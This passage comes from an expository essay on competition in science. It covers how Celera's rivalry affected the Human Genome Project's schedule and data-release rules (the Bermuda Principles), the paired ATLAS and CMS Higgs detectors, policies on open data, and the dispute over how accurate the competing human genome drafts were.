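Celera could also have made the funders spend less, as firms do in Loury's version. According to Sulston, when Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust first heard of Venter's plan, he feared that the Trust's governors would see no point in paying for a job someone else was about to do. Venter suggested publicly that the HGP leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. James Watson, the first head of the NIH's part of the project, worried that people would think the public side could not win.

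Instead, the funders spent more, and the HGP brought its dates forward twice.

| Date of plan | Target for a draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-1998 | None | 2005 |
| September 1998 | 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The order of events suggests that Celera was the cause. At the end of May 1998, three weeks after Venter's announcement, the HGP's advisers still wanted a finished sequence "by the year 2005, and sooner if at all possible", according to Collins's written statement to the House. By September, the target was 2003. Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* reports that Venter "blindsided" the project's leaders, who spent the summer rethinking their schedule.

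In public, the leaders gave other reasons. "This is not a race," Collins told the subcommittee, adding that the HGP should not drastically change its strategy until Celera had produced some data. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) credited the new date to a year and a half of planning that involved hundreds of scientists. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) acknowledged the long review but said the timing looked like a response to industry. The project's leaders attributed the second change to the efficiency of their pilot studies, while some researchers also credited the race, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*.

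Sulston's account of the private discussions supports those researchers. He had strong reason to deny Celera credit, yet he writes that Venter's arrival "forced us to look for a strategy that would get visible results quickly". Eric Lander, who ran the sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, believed that Venter could do what he promised. By Sulston's account, Lander argued within days that the HGP should match Celera's speed and leave finishing the sequence until later. Lander was also competing with other public laboratories, and Sulston later concluded that he had been positioning his centre to become the largest producer of raw sequence.

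The decision to aim for a draft by spring 2000 came at a meeting in Houston in February 1999. Collins proposed it, and recalled for Sulston's book that he had thought the five largest centres could produce a draft in about a year. Bob Waterston, who led the laboratory in St. Louis, doubted it was feasible. Sulston backed Collins, partly because of what he calls "the Celera threat". When Venter heard the new timetable, he said it had "nothing to do with reality".

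### Other causes of the faster schedule

The technology was improving at the same time. Perkin-Elmer's new machine drew DNA through fine tubes instead of slabs of gel, handled 96 samples at once and worked several times faster than the previous model. The public laboratories had known about this technology for some time, and their demand had helped bring it about. Sulston says they fully intended to use it. The HGP would therefore have sped up somewhat even without Celera, although it might have bought fewer machines or bought them later.

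The HGP had also been preparing to expand. In December 1994, more than three years before Celera, Sulston urged the Wellcome Trust to pay for sequencing most of the genome by 2001. The Trust did not then give him the money to sequence a third of it. The American pilot projects started in 1996, and the Human Genome Project Information Archive attributes the 1998 expansion to their success. The Sanger Centre's pending request to the Trust that spring was meant to match American commitments expected within months.

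Celera's effect on the Trust's decision is therefore hard to judge. On 13 May 1998, Sulston presented the governors with a case prepared long before and a single handwritten slide, to which he had added a line about Venter's company. He told them that Britain could not keep a leading role with only a sixth of the genome, and that Venter's arrival made a strong public effort crucial. The reviewers' reports were all favourable. Morgan recalled that "everyone's dander was up". The application had a good chance even without Celera, but the Trust had held back once before, and Celera gave it a reason not to do so again.

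The American money came later, in March 1999, when the NIH made its awards to three large centres and the Department of Energy put $40 million into its own. Moore (2001), a journalist writing in Genome Biology, wrote that Venter had "fired a starting pistol" that forced governments and the Trust to divert money to sequencing. That is too strong for the Trust, which already had the application. The claim is more plausible for the American funders, who feared that Congress might stop paying for a project that a company seemed about to finish.

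Celera's influence is clearest in the Human Genome Project's decision to rush out a draft. New machines and a bigger budget would have helped the project even if it had not separated sequencing from finishing, a step that several of its own scientists opposed. The 2003 date for the finished sequence owes more to plans and technology that existed before Celera.

### How much time the race saved

Celera was making a draft sequence, while the HGP's 2005 target was for a finished one. Journalists in 1998 often compared the two directly and reported that Celera would finish four years earlier at a tenth of the cost. Sulston estimated that finishing accounts for at least half the cost, and the HGP's $3 billion budget also covered the worm, yeast and fly genomes, new technology and research on ethics.

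The claim that Celera saved the HGP a year or so is easier to defend than the claim that it caused the whole of the early finish, though nobody can measure the saving. The larger claim holds only if the project would otherwise have kept to a date set in 1990, even with faster machines and advisers who wanted to finish sooner. The project also had a record of beating its plans, and Collins testified that it had met or exceeded all its goals so far at about 25 percent below the expected cost.

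At the time of the Houston meeting, the HGP had finished about 15 percent of the genome. Its existing method could have finished about half by the end of 2000. Instead, the HGP produced a draft in June 2000 that contained sequence for more than 85 percent, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. So researchers had a rough version of perhaps a third of the genome one to three years before they would have had a finished one. The real gain was smaller, because the old method would also have put some unfinished sequence into the databases.

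The rush to produce a draft of the human genome does not seem to have made the final sequence arrive any sooner. In June 2000, the National Human Genome Research Institute expected the final sequence "considerably ahead" of 2003, but it came in April 2003. The draft also did not cause the long delay that some of its opponents had feared.

In the patent-race model, the time saved has to be weighed against the money spent to save it. The Human Genome Project (2000) estimated that it would spend $250 million worldwide on its draft, and Celera's original budget was $300 million. Much of this money paid for the same information twice, since Celera built its version partly from public data and the public project went on to sequence everything itself. Private investors paid Celera's share, but it still counts as a cost to society. However, some of Celera's money went to testing the shotgun method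 on a large genome, which was useful to everyone who sequenced one afterwards.

### Two detectors for one particle

Duplication looks less wasteful when the second team's purpose is to check the first. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, set up this kind of rivalry at its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, designed separate detectors to look for the same new particles. The detectors have different magnets and measure particles in different ways, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A single detector might have reached a first result for less money, since each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs to build.

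On 4 July 2012, both teams announced that they had found a new particle, which physicists soon identified as the Higgs boson. ATLAS put its mass at about 126 gigaelectronvolts and CMS at about 125, a difference within their margins of error. Each had a signal of about five standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries if there were no such particle. Because the two results agreed, an undetected fault in either detector was also a much less likely explanation.

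The two teams competed. In April 2011, somebody leaked an internal ATLAS note claiming signs of a Higgs at a lower mass, which further data did not support. But CERN had the teams present their results on the same morning, and their papers appeared side by side in the same journal. A team that needed another week to check its work risked far less than a crystallographer with an unknown rival. CMS physicists also hid the most important part of their 2012 data from themselves until they had settled on a method of analysis, so that what they hoped to find could not influence their choices.

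A second detector doesn't remove every source of error. Both teams rely on the same accelerator and on much of the same theory, and chance can produce a similar signal in both detectors. In December 2015, both teams saw a small excess of photon pairs at about 750 gigaelectronvolts, though neither claimed a discovery. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, which disappeared in 2016 as more data came in.

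Astronomers also work in large collaborations and share much of their data, but competition for jobs and grants does not necessarily give them this kind of check. For *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2017), Heuritsch interviewed nine researchers and students at Leiden Observatory. They said that curiosity drove them, and they judged good research by whether it was true. In their experience, the demand for publications led to premature papers and to results that others found hard to replicate. Nine people at one successful institute cannot represent a whole field, but their account suggests that competition improves results when rivals test the same claim and can make them worse when rivals are compared by how many papers they publish.

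### What speed is worth

Collins gave the House subcommittee a personal reason for wanting the genome soon. He had spent almost ten years looking for the gene behind cystic fibrosis, while explaining to families whose children were getting sicker that he had not found it yet. By 1997, researchers using the HGP's maps needed only months to find a gene for Parkinson's disease. When the HGP announced its draft sequence, which was still incomplete, the National Human Genome Research Institute said researchers had already used it to pinpoint dozens of disease genes.

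Any benefit from having the genome sooner has to be weighed against the harm from Celera's restrictions. Williams estimates that they reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent for the genes they covered, which were only about 6 percent of known genes. Her study does not measure the value of having the genome sooner.

By a crude calculation, the race would have made up for the loss if it brought the whole genome forward by about seven weeks. Suppose that all genes attract equal research and that the loss lasted for the nine years from 2001 to 2009. A quarter of the work on 6 percent of genes is 1.5 percent of all gene research, or about seven weeks' worth over nine years. If the race brought forward only a third of the genome, it would have had to do so by about five months to make up for the loss.

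## The view that reward and disclosure rules decide the outcome

On the third view, the effect of a race depends on what earns a reward and on what competitors have to show one another before it ends. Its supporters would use these rules to explain why rivalry made crystallographers hasty but made the discovery of the Higgs boson more believable. Crystallographers could keep their projects secret and lost credit if they came second, whereas CERN's two teams announced their results together.

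The main evidence for this view is the Bermuda Principles, under which the Human Genome Project released its DNA sequence within about a day of producing it. The project's laboratories still competed for grants and for shares of the genome to sequence, but they were no longer supposed to gain an advantage by withholding data.

### From worms to Bermuda

The practice came from biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which Sydney Brenner chose for his research in Cambridge in the 1960s. Scientists who trained with him set up worm laboratories elsewhere. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, these laboratories shared results long before publication, at first through meetings and a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, partly to avoid repeating one another's work. Sharing was easier for Brenner's own staff, whose funding did not depend on quick papers, than for people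 who needed a doctorate or a permanent job. There was also little money to fight over, because worm research was unlikely to lead to products that anyone could sell.

Until 1993, John Sulston and Bob Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm genome, held back unfinished sequence because it contained too many errors. Then better software made the computer's first assembly of the fragments more reliable and gave each base a quality score. By 1995, their policy was to post unfinished sequence immediately, though in January 1996 the St. Louis laboratory was posting nightly and the Sanger Centre only weekly.

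The following month, about 50 scientists and funders met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. The American rule, dating from 1992, gave laboratories six months to release their data. Sulston and Waterston proposed immediate release of any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases, because they thought shorter stretches were too likely to be wrong. A second meeting, in 1997, raised the threshold to 2,000 bases. Laboratories were to submit finished sequence to the public databases immediately. Sulston wrote "preferably daily" in his whiteboard draft, but the published version said only that some centres would release data every day.

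### Why release rough data every day

Daily release was useful because many laboratories were working on the same genome and each needed to know what the others had done. They announced which regions they planned to sequence in a public index, and from 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. This stopped laboratories from reserving regions they were unlikely to sequence. It also made slow laboratories conspicuous, an effect that Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called "punishment by public humiliation".

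The 1997 meeting also set the standard for finished sequence at 99.99 percent accuracy, with a goal of no gaps. To check the work, centres agreed to exchange raw data, reassemble it and compare the result with what the original laboratory had put in the database. Two centres would receive the same data, in the hope that they would compete to find errors. The HGP therefore combined its speed rule for rough data with an accuracy rule for finished data that a laboratory could not meet just by working fast.

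Early release also served Sulston's aim of preventing patents, at least on stretches of DNA whose function was unknown. The drug maker Merck shared this aim because it worried that other firms' broad patents would block its research. In 1994, it announced that it would pay for a public index of gene fragments. Waterston's laboratory sequenced the fragments and put them in GenBank within 48 hours, reaching about 163,000 by August 1995. Commercial ownership therefore doesn't always push a company towards secrecy. Merck used sequence to develop the drugs it sold, whereas Celera would later sell the sequence itself.

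Many delegates at the Bermuda meeting disliked the proposal. One said, "I don't want to see sloppy stuff out there," and another spoke of colleagues who were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine or technician was working properly. Craig Venter, who had not yet founded Celera, and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that scientists should be cautious about releasing data that nobody had reviewed thoroughly.

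Sulston answered that the daily data were a pre-release, which people could use at their own risk or ignore, and that releasing them would not make the finished sequence worse. This is persuasive for specialists, who knew what the warnings on the data meant, but less so for everyone else. When GenBank agreed to accept unfinished sequence, it put the data in a separate division because errors could spoil later research. The objectors were also right that the data didn't have to be released daily. The mouse project released data every 30 days, which might have helped researchers coordinate nearly as well. The HGP's experience is good evidence for releasing data long before publication, but it is not much evidence on whether 24 hours was better than a month.

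### Grants, letters and threats

The delegates approved the principles in a non-binding show of hands, but the Wellcome Trust and the NIH enforced them in 1996 by making rapid release a condition of their sequencing grants. Williams adds that a laboratory that broke the rules could expect this to count against it when it next applied for money.

The NIH could demand the data but could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives American universities and other grantees the first right to patent what they invent with public money. Instead, the NIH told its grantees that raw sequence was "inappropriate material for patent filing" and said it would watch what they did. It could have sought an exemption from the Act for exceptional circumstances, but never did. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that grantees seem to have voluntarily avoided patenting raw sequence, while continuing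 to patent genes whose function they had worked out.

Publishing at once posed little risk to patent rights under American law, which gave inventors a year after publication to apply. Many other countries allowed no such delay, so a German or Japanese laboratory that published at once could lose the right to patent even a real invention. Laboratories in Germany's genome programme could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and the research ministry had promised eight drug and chemical companies privileged access for the three months after that.

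In March 1997, Francis Collins of the NIH and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a programme on those terms was not part of the HGP. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998, the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories. It later said it could not trace any patent to the companies' early access.

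Japan received a similar letter in 1998, because finished sequence there could take as long as six months to become public. The Japanese funding agency never changed its written policy, but let the main sequencing group ignore it. China had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

Even those who had signed up complied unevenly. In 1997, some centres released data only every three months, for technical reasons. The pressure worked as well as it did because everyone facing it wanted grants or a place in the project, and two funders controlled most of both.

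### When only one side has to publish

The disclosure rules of the Human Genome Project (HGP) applied only to the groups it funded, which did not include Celera. The HGP placed no conditions on the use of its data, so Celera could add each night's public sequence to its own database and still charge for access. The HGP could not restrict or charge for its own data in response, because it was funded to provide free data to everyone.

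An extension of Heesen's example of Ann and Bob shows the effect of such a one-sided rule. The numbers are again illustrative. Each stage takes either scientist a year on average, and the first is worth one unit of credit and the second nine. A scientist who is free to hold back the first stage does so when ahead. As before, a scientist who catches up publishes the first stage. The credits are what each scientist can expect before the race begins.

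| Who must publish the first stage at once | Ann's expected credit | Bob's expected credit | Average time to finish both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.0 | 5.0 | 12 months |
| Ann only | 4.1 | 5.9 | 13.5 months |
| Neither | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15 months |

If the rule binds both, neither is worse off on average, and the discovery comes three months sooner because neither spends time on a stage the other has completed. If it binds only Ann, she loses and Bob gains. The public still does better than with no rule, which is a reason for a public funder to require openness from its own laboratories even when a competitor won't reciprocate, though the scientists who lose out may disagree.

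The example leaves out one advantage the HGP had, which was that Celera could no longer charge for a gene once the HGP had published it. The HGP's progress therefore steadily reduced what Celera could earn. That worked only because the HGP's funders were willing to pay for sequencing everything, including what Celera had already sequenced.

Celera's arrival also strengthened the public side's commitment to the rule, at least in part because openness was its best argument for survival. Collins told Congress in 1998 that Celera's promise to publish every three months was weaker than daily release and that the company's shareholders might change their minds. Celera never released its data quarterly. Waterston doubted that the Bermuda Principles would have had the same impact without a competitor to contrast them with.

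A public project can also try to bind the people who use its data. The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002 to catalogue common genetic differences between people, did this with a licence, reproduced by KEI (2025), an organisation that works on intellectual property. Users had to promise not to file patents that would restrict others' use of the data, and to share the data only with people who had accepted the same terms. These terms applied even to companies that had no grant to lose. But they also prevented scientists from printing individual genotypes in a paper, because readers had not accepted the licence. The project later dropped the requirement. A similar licence on the HGP's sequence might have restrained Celera, but it would also have restricted everyone else's use of the data.

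### Paying for the result

A government can pay a company for a discovery instead of restricting what the company does with it. Williams suggests that, once Celera had entered the race, a lump-sum reward might have served the public better than letting the company sell restricted access. She also mentions the patent buyout, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1998. In Kremer's scheme, a government auctions a patent to find out what it is worth to private buyers. It then usually pays the inventor that price plus a mark-up and lets anyone use the invention. In a few randomly chosen cases, the highest bidder gets the patent instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid what they think it is worth.

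Buyouts and prizes differ in how many teams they draw into a race. In the earlier patent-race example, a patent worth $300 million attracted six teams, although two would have been best for the public. A buyout at $300 million would make the result free to use but would still attract six teams, and adding Kremer's mark-up would attract more. A $100 million prize, offered in advance in place of a patent, would attract two, since each could expect to win $50 million on average, enough to cover its costs. To set the prize at the right amount, however, the government has to know beforehand what it wants and roughly what each team will spend.

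A prize can also reward quality if someone can check the result. For example, a prize for a sequence that met the HGP's own standard would have given nobody a reason to stop at a draft. Such terms are much harder to write for a discovery that nobody can describe in advance.

Neither tool removes the pressure for secrecy during the race, because only the winner gets paid. Celera would also have been an awkward case for a buyout, because its control rested mostly on contracts and was going to lapse within about two years. A government would have had to decide how much to pay to get access that much sooner. And if companies came to expect buyouts, some might enter races against public projects mainly to be paid to leave.

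### Credit for the others

In a priority race, the corresponding reform is to give more credit to whoever comes second. In the illustrative version of Hill and Stein's model, giving the loser a generous share of the credit restored most of the quality lost to racing. Journals can help without spending anything. In 2018, PLOS Biology announced that it would consider papers from scooped scientists for six months after the rival's paper appeared.

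Dasgupta and David objected that a runner-up cannot prove that she worked independently. A dated deposit, like those in the races that Hill and Stein studied, is strong evidence that she did. But journals have no control over the runner-up's other losses. A patent still goes to only one side, and customers have little reason to pay for the same database twice.

Scientists who release data early also risk having somebody else publish the analysis first. The Bermuda Principles did not at first address this risk. By 2003, as Genome Biology (2003) reported, the American funders let others use unpublished sequence for anything except the first paper on a complete genome or other large-scale analysis. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) lists protecting the data producers' right to publish first among five aims behind the rules for shared genome data. The arrangement reduces what data producers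 stand to lose by being open. However, it relied mostly on good manners, and a scientist outside the field's circle of colleagues and funders had less to fear from breaking it.

### Journals as enforcers, then and now

Journals can require disclosure from people whom funders cannot, including company scientists who want the credit of a publication. By 1992, at least 36 journals required authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused to join them because he thought it was not a journal's business, and some published sequences took a year or more to appear in a database. Journals have no power over scientists until they submit a paper, so they cannot make anyone share data during a race. They also have less power when their editors badly want a paper. *Science*, for example, let Celera publish while keeping the data on the company's own website.

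Rules on sharing data are now common, though many are weak. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (2026) found that most of the field's journals merely encourage authors to share their research data publicly, and only 7 percent require them to share all of it in every case.

Biomedical authors now write statements about their data more often than they share the data. Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, classified nearly 6.9 million open-access articles. The share with a statement on data availability rose from 2 percent in 2011 to 68 percent in 2025. But in 2025 only 10.5 percent of articles had a statement naming a repository, while 19 percent offered the data on request. Such requests often fail. In two earlier studies that they cite, researchers who emailed authors for such data got them less than 40 percent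 of the time in one and less than 20 percent in the other.

Lawrimore, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?*, applied a stricter test to 951,949 articles from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and detected open data in 8.7 percent. The figures were 22.1 percent for the Wellcome Trust and 16.4 percent for the NIH, the two funders that had enforced the Bermuda Principles. The software misses over a third of genuine statements, so the true share of authors who say they have deposited data is higher. The share whose data others can use may well be lower, since some links don't lead to usable data.

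Some journals that require deposit did far better. *Genome Research* reached 76 percent, and *Nature Genetics* about 93 percent after a correction for articles that the software could only partly read. These strict journals are concentrated in genetics and structural biology, where databases have existed for decades and sharing is routine, so Lawrimore and colleagues warn against concluding that a strict journal succeeds where a funder fails.

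A comparison within one journal avoids that problem, though other things may have changed at the same time. *Ecology Letters* used to ask authors only for a statement about data when they submitted a paper, then began to require a link to the data or code. *From policy to practice* compared 201 submissions from before the change with 291 from after it. The share with a link rose significantly, so the rule changed what some authors did, but most still did not provide one.

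Compliance seems to improve when someone checks it and non-compliance costs money. *Funders open access mandates* (2026) cites an analysis of 12 funders by Larivière and Sugimoto, who found better compliance where funders monitored it and imposed financial consequences. That analysis concerned free access to papers, which is easier to verify than usable data. The Bermuda funders also had the advantage of a small project with one kind of data and a public index where anyone could see who was behind. By contrast, the NIH now appears as a funder on more than 85,000 of the articles that Lawrimore and colleagues examined, all published within an 18-month period.

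## How accurate the two genome drafts were

The accuracy standard that the HGP's laboratories agreed on in Bermuda applied only to finished sequence. By February 2001, the HGP had finished about a third of what it had sequenced, and Celera had decided to stop at a draft. For the next three years, the two sides argued in public about which draft was better and whether Celera's draft was really its own work.

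### How to rebuild a genome from fragments

Sequencing machines of the time could read only several hundred letters of DNA in a row, so both sides used shotgun sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and others developed around 1980. The laboratory breaks up many copies of the same DNA, so the fragments overlap. Each stretch of letters from the machine is called a read, and Celera's reads averaged 543 letters. A computer finds reads whose ends match and joins them into longer continuous stretches called contigs.

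Laboratories put the contigs in order by reading both ends of DNA pieces of known length. If a piece is 10,000 letters long and its ends fall in two different contigs, those contigs must lie close together, with a gap of roughly known size between them. A chain of linked contigs is called a scaffold. Laboratories then place each scaffold on a chromosome using landmarks with known positions.

Coverage is the average number of reads that contain a given letter. If N reads of L letters each fall at random on a genome of G letters, one read misses a particular letter with probability 1 − L/G. All N reads miss it with probability (1 − L/G)^N, which is close to e^(−c), where c = NL/G is the coverage. Twofold coverage therefore misses 13.5 percent of the genome, fivefold 0.7 percent and tenfold 0.005 percent.

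The number of contigs also falls steeply as coverage rises. A contig ends where no further read overlaps its last one by enough letters for the match to be recognised. If that minimum overlap is t letters, N reads of length L at coverage c produce about N × e^(−c(1 − t/L)) contigs. With Celera's read length and a minimum overlap of 40 letters, the human genome would form about 5,000 contigs at tenfold coverage and about 200,000 at 5.3-fold.

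These formulas don't account for the repeats that had worried the HGP's scientists. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares these repeats to the blue sky in a jigsaw puzzle. If the program places a repeat without enough evidence, it may join two distant parts of the genome, but if it leaves the repeat unplaced, the result is a gap.

### One clone at a time, or everything at once

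The large pieces that the HGP mapped before sequencing are called clones, because laboratories grew copies of them in bacteria. Each was at least 150,000 letters long. The HGP chose an overlapping set and used the shotgun method on each clone separately. A repeat then causes trouble only if it occurs twice within the same clone, and the map shows roughly where each assembled clone belongs in the genome.

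Celera's whole-genome shotgun method skipped mapping and preparing clones. This did not save much money, because those steps made up no more than about a tenth of the cost of sequencing. The HGP's scientists had expected the method to produce plenty of human sequence, but they doubted that anyone could finish that sequence cheaply.

Forecasts in 1998 and 1999 differed widely. Venter expected tenfold coverage to leave fewer than 5,000 contigs, which is about what the formula gives if repeats don't interfere with assembly. Maynard Olson expected more than 100,000 separate pieces, far too many to place on the chromosomes.

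Celera stopped sequencing at about half the planned coverage and combined its reads with the HGP's public data. Its paper reported two assemblies. Celera produced the first by assembling the whole genome at once. For the second, it used the HGP's clones to sort the data into 3,845 regions and assembled each region separately. Celera based all the paper's biological findings on the second assembly.

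The figures below are from *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), by Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who took them from the two sides' papers. Percentages are of the roughly 2.9 billion letters of the genome that the technology of the day could read.

| | Celera, all at once | Celera, by region | HGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage used | 5.1 Celera + 7.5 HGP | 5.1 Celera + 7.5 HGP | 7.5 HGP |
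| Genome assembled | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| Contigs | 221,036 | 170,033 | 149,821 |
| Scaffolds | 118,968 | 53,591 | 87,757 |
| Pieces to place on chromosomes | 118,968 | 3,845 | 942 |

Neither side had clearly assembled more sequence. Of ten of the longest human genes, six had both ends on the same contig in the public draft and seven in Celera's. The drafts differed more in how easy it was to position their pieces along the genome. In the version Celera assembled all at once, the scaffolds longer than 30,000 letters were few enough to position, but they held only about 80 percent of the readable genome.

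The HGP's draft also had an ordering problem, because a typical unfinished clone consisted of about 20 contigs in no particular order. Kent and Haussler's *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler* describes the program that merged the contigs of some 30,000 clones and arranged them using evidence such as paired reads and the sequences of known genes.

The HGP's side immediately claimed victory. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* argued that Celera had used 68 percent more data than the HGP to produce a draft that was only about as good, and concluded that the pure whole-genome shotgun method had failed on the human genome. But Celera had not published an assembly made purely by that method, so nobody outside the company could yet know whether the method had failed.

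### The argument over the shredded reads

A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston continued the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They mainly objected to how Celera had combined the two sets of data. Celera had cut the HGP's assembled contigs into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by exactly half, instead of using the HGP's original reads.

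Celera said it cut up the contigs to break any wrong joins in them. Waterston and colleagues accepted that aim as reasonable but objected to the even spacing of the reads. Real reads at twofold coverage leave 13.5 percent of the sequence unread, and many neighbouring reads overlap too little for a program to detect. Evenly spaced reads at the same coverage leave no gaps, and every overlap is 275 letters long, so a program can join them back into the original contigs without being given their order.

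To show the size of the effect, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in three ways and had an assembly program put it back together. They measured the results by N50, the length for which half of the sequence lies in contigs at least that long.

| Reads from chromosome 22 | N50 contig length (letters) |
|---|---|
| Twofold coverage, evenly spaced | 421,000 |
| Twofold coverage, random | about 2,000 or less |
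| Fivefold coverage, random | 11,000 |

The evenly spaced reads produced contigs almost 40 times as long as those from random reads, even though the random reads had two and a half times the coverage. Waterston and colleagues concluded that Celera's paper provided neither a real test of the whole-genome shotgun nor an independent sequence of the human genome. They added that the method might well work and that they expected it to be useful for drafts of other genomes.

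In April 2002, Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that chromosome 22 was far too easy a test. It makes up only about 1 percent of the genome, and its sequence was finished. Most of what Celera had downloaded was draft sequence in contigs of 6,000 to 8,000 letters, with up to 4 percent of letters wrong near the ends. A program that joins overlapping reads from such data has to tolerate mismatches, so it may also join reads from different copies of a repeat. The group reran the simulation under increasingly realistic conditions.

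| Evenly cut reads | Match required in overlaps | N50 contig length (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone | 100% | 2,488,500 |
| Chromosome 22 alone | 94% | 256,000 |
| Chromosome 22, mixed with all the HGP's data | 94% | 20,400 |
| All the HGP's data | 94% | 6,800 |

Myers and colleagues also pointed out that they had cut up 677,708 separate contigs, not the HGP's assembled genome. Reassembling every contig perfectly would have produced 677,708 pieces in no order. Celera's 27 million paired reads supplied the order. The pieces of DNA between the paired ends covered the genome almost 39 times over, though the reads themselves covered it only about five times. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, while half of the HGP's lay in scaffolds shorter than 270,000.

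The reply weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it. An N50 of 6,800 letters is about the length of the contigs that the HGP had released, so the even cutting still preserved a good deal of the HGP's work over short distances, though imperfectly. In the simulation, reads from 677,708 contigs formed about 2.1 million contigs. Celera could copy little over long distances, because the HGP's draft contigs were mostly unordered. Most likely, Celera took much of its local sequence from the HGP and worked out most of the long-range order itself. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the method.

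They also criticized the HGP's draft after checking it against their paired reads and finding an ordering mistake every 70,000 letters on average. About 15 percent of the two sides' combined sequence appeared in only one draft.

Waterston, Lander and Sulston renewed their challenge in the same journal in 2003, and Celera's scientists again defended the independence of their assemblies. More simulations could not settle the matter. The obvious test was to assemble the genome without the HGP's sequence, but only Celera could do it, because outsiders had access only to an assembly that included the public data, not to Celera's reads alone.

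### A test against the reference

Celera had made such an assembly in December 2001, the same month that Waterston and colleagues completed their first critique. Celera's reply to the critique four months later did not mention the assembly. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues published the results in February 2004 in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, which compared the assembly with the HGP's nearly finished reference sequence of 2003. They also deposited Celera's human assemblies in GenBank so that others could check the comparison.

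The new assembly used Celera's reads and improved software, but it was still not wholly independent of public data. Celera added 104,000 pairs of public reads from the ends of clones to help with long-range order, and used public maps to place the scaffolds on chromosomes. But it left out the HGP's assembled sequence, the subject of the earlier argument.

Istrail and colleagues scored five assemblies against the reference. The public draft in the table was built from December 2000 data and is close to the one the HGP published. The last row gives the share of the reference's 152 million duplicated letters that each assembly recovered.

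| | Celera 2001, all at once | Celera 2001, by region | HGP, Dec 2000 | Celera's reads, Dec 2001 | HGP, Dec 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference covered | 87% | 88% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Matching sequence in correct order | 80% | 79% | 73% | 96% | 77% |
| N50 contig length (letters) | 53,000 | 98,000 | 110,000 | 23,000 | 575,000 |
| Duplicated sequence recovered | 18% | 36% | 71% | 46% | 79% |

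The drafts of the human genome celebrated in 2000 and 2001 were similar in accuracy. Each covered less than 90% of the reference and had at least a fifth of its matching sequence out of order or unplaced. Celera's versions were better ordered, but the public draft had longer contigs and recovered far more of the duplicated DNA.

The assembly from Celera's reads shows that the Sanger Institute had been wrong to dismiss the method. The assembly had better long-range order than any other of the time, with 99 percent of the sequence in 330 large scaffolds. It also filled or partly filled 174 gaps in the reference. The HGP had made the reference, so the comparison was hardly biased towards Celera, though the company's scientists chose the measures.

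Istrail and colleagues also used the results to answer the charge of copying. If Celera's two 2001 assemblies had been the public draft with a little added, they should have contained nearly all of it, but neither did. On a scale from 0 (no more overlap than chance would produce) to 1 (one assembly contains the other), the all-at-once version scored 0.20 with the public draft and 0.58 with the later assembly from Celera's reads. The regional version, which relied on the HGP's clones, scored higher with the public draft, at 0.37.

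They also measured how much the HGP's sequence added to Celera's assembly. With the same software, adding the public data to Celera's reads reconstructed another 3.4 percent of the genome. That gain is small, but it includes most of the gap filling within scaffolds, and it depends on software that Celera did not have when it wrote its first paper. The 2004 result shows that Celera's data and method were sound, but the 2001 paper was still not a clean test of either.

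The new assembly's contigs were short because coverage was low. It had 211,493 contigs, close to the 200,000 that the formula predicts for 5.3-fold coverage, which was Celera's later count for the same reads. For the tenfold coverage Celera had planned, the formula predicts about one-fortieth as many. Most of the gaps were short and lay between contigs whose order was known, so Istrail and colleagues thought they would be easy to close.

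Venter told Holding (2004, *Celera defends human sequence*) that he hoped the paper would end "all this whining" about Celera's dependence on public data. Waterston was not persuaded and told Genome Biology, "They've not completed the experiment," meaning that Celera had never turned a shotgun draft into a finished sequence. He said Gerald Rubin's laboratory had spent two or three years trying to finish the fruit fly sequence that Celera had started.

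### Why duplicated DNA went missing

The scaffolds in Celera's assembly lacked 170 million letters of the reference sequence. More than 83 million of those letters involved segmental duplications, which are long stretches of DNA that occur in two or more places in nearly identical form.

A program that tolerates mismatches can easily merge two copies of a duplicated sequence into one. Celera's software treated overlaps that were at least 94 percent alike as equivalent, because reads contained errors and the company had used DNA from five people. Two copies that are 97 percent alike differ by only about 16 letters in a read of 543, well within that tolerance. The paired reads help only if one end of a pair lies in unique sequence outside the duplication. When the program merges two copies, it puts the reads from both in one place, and the assembled genome comes out too short.

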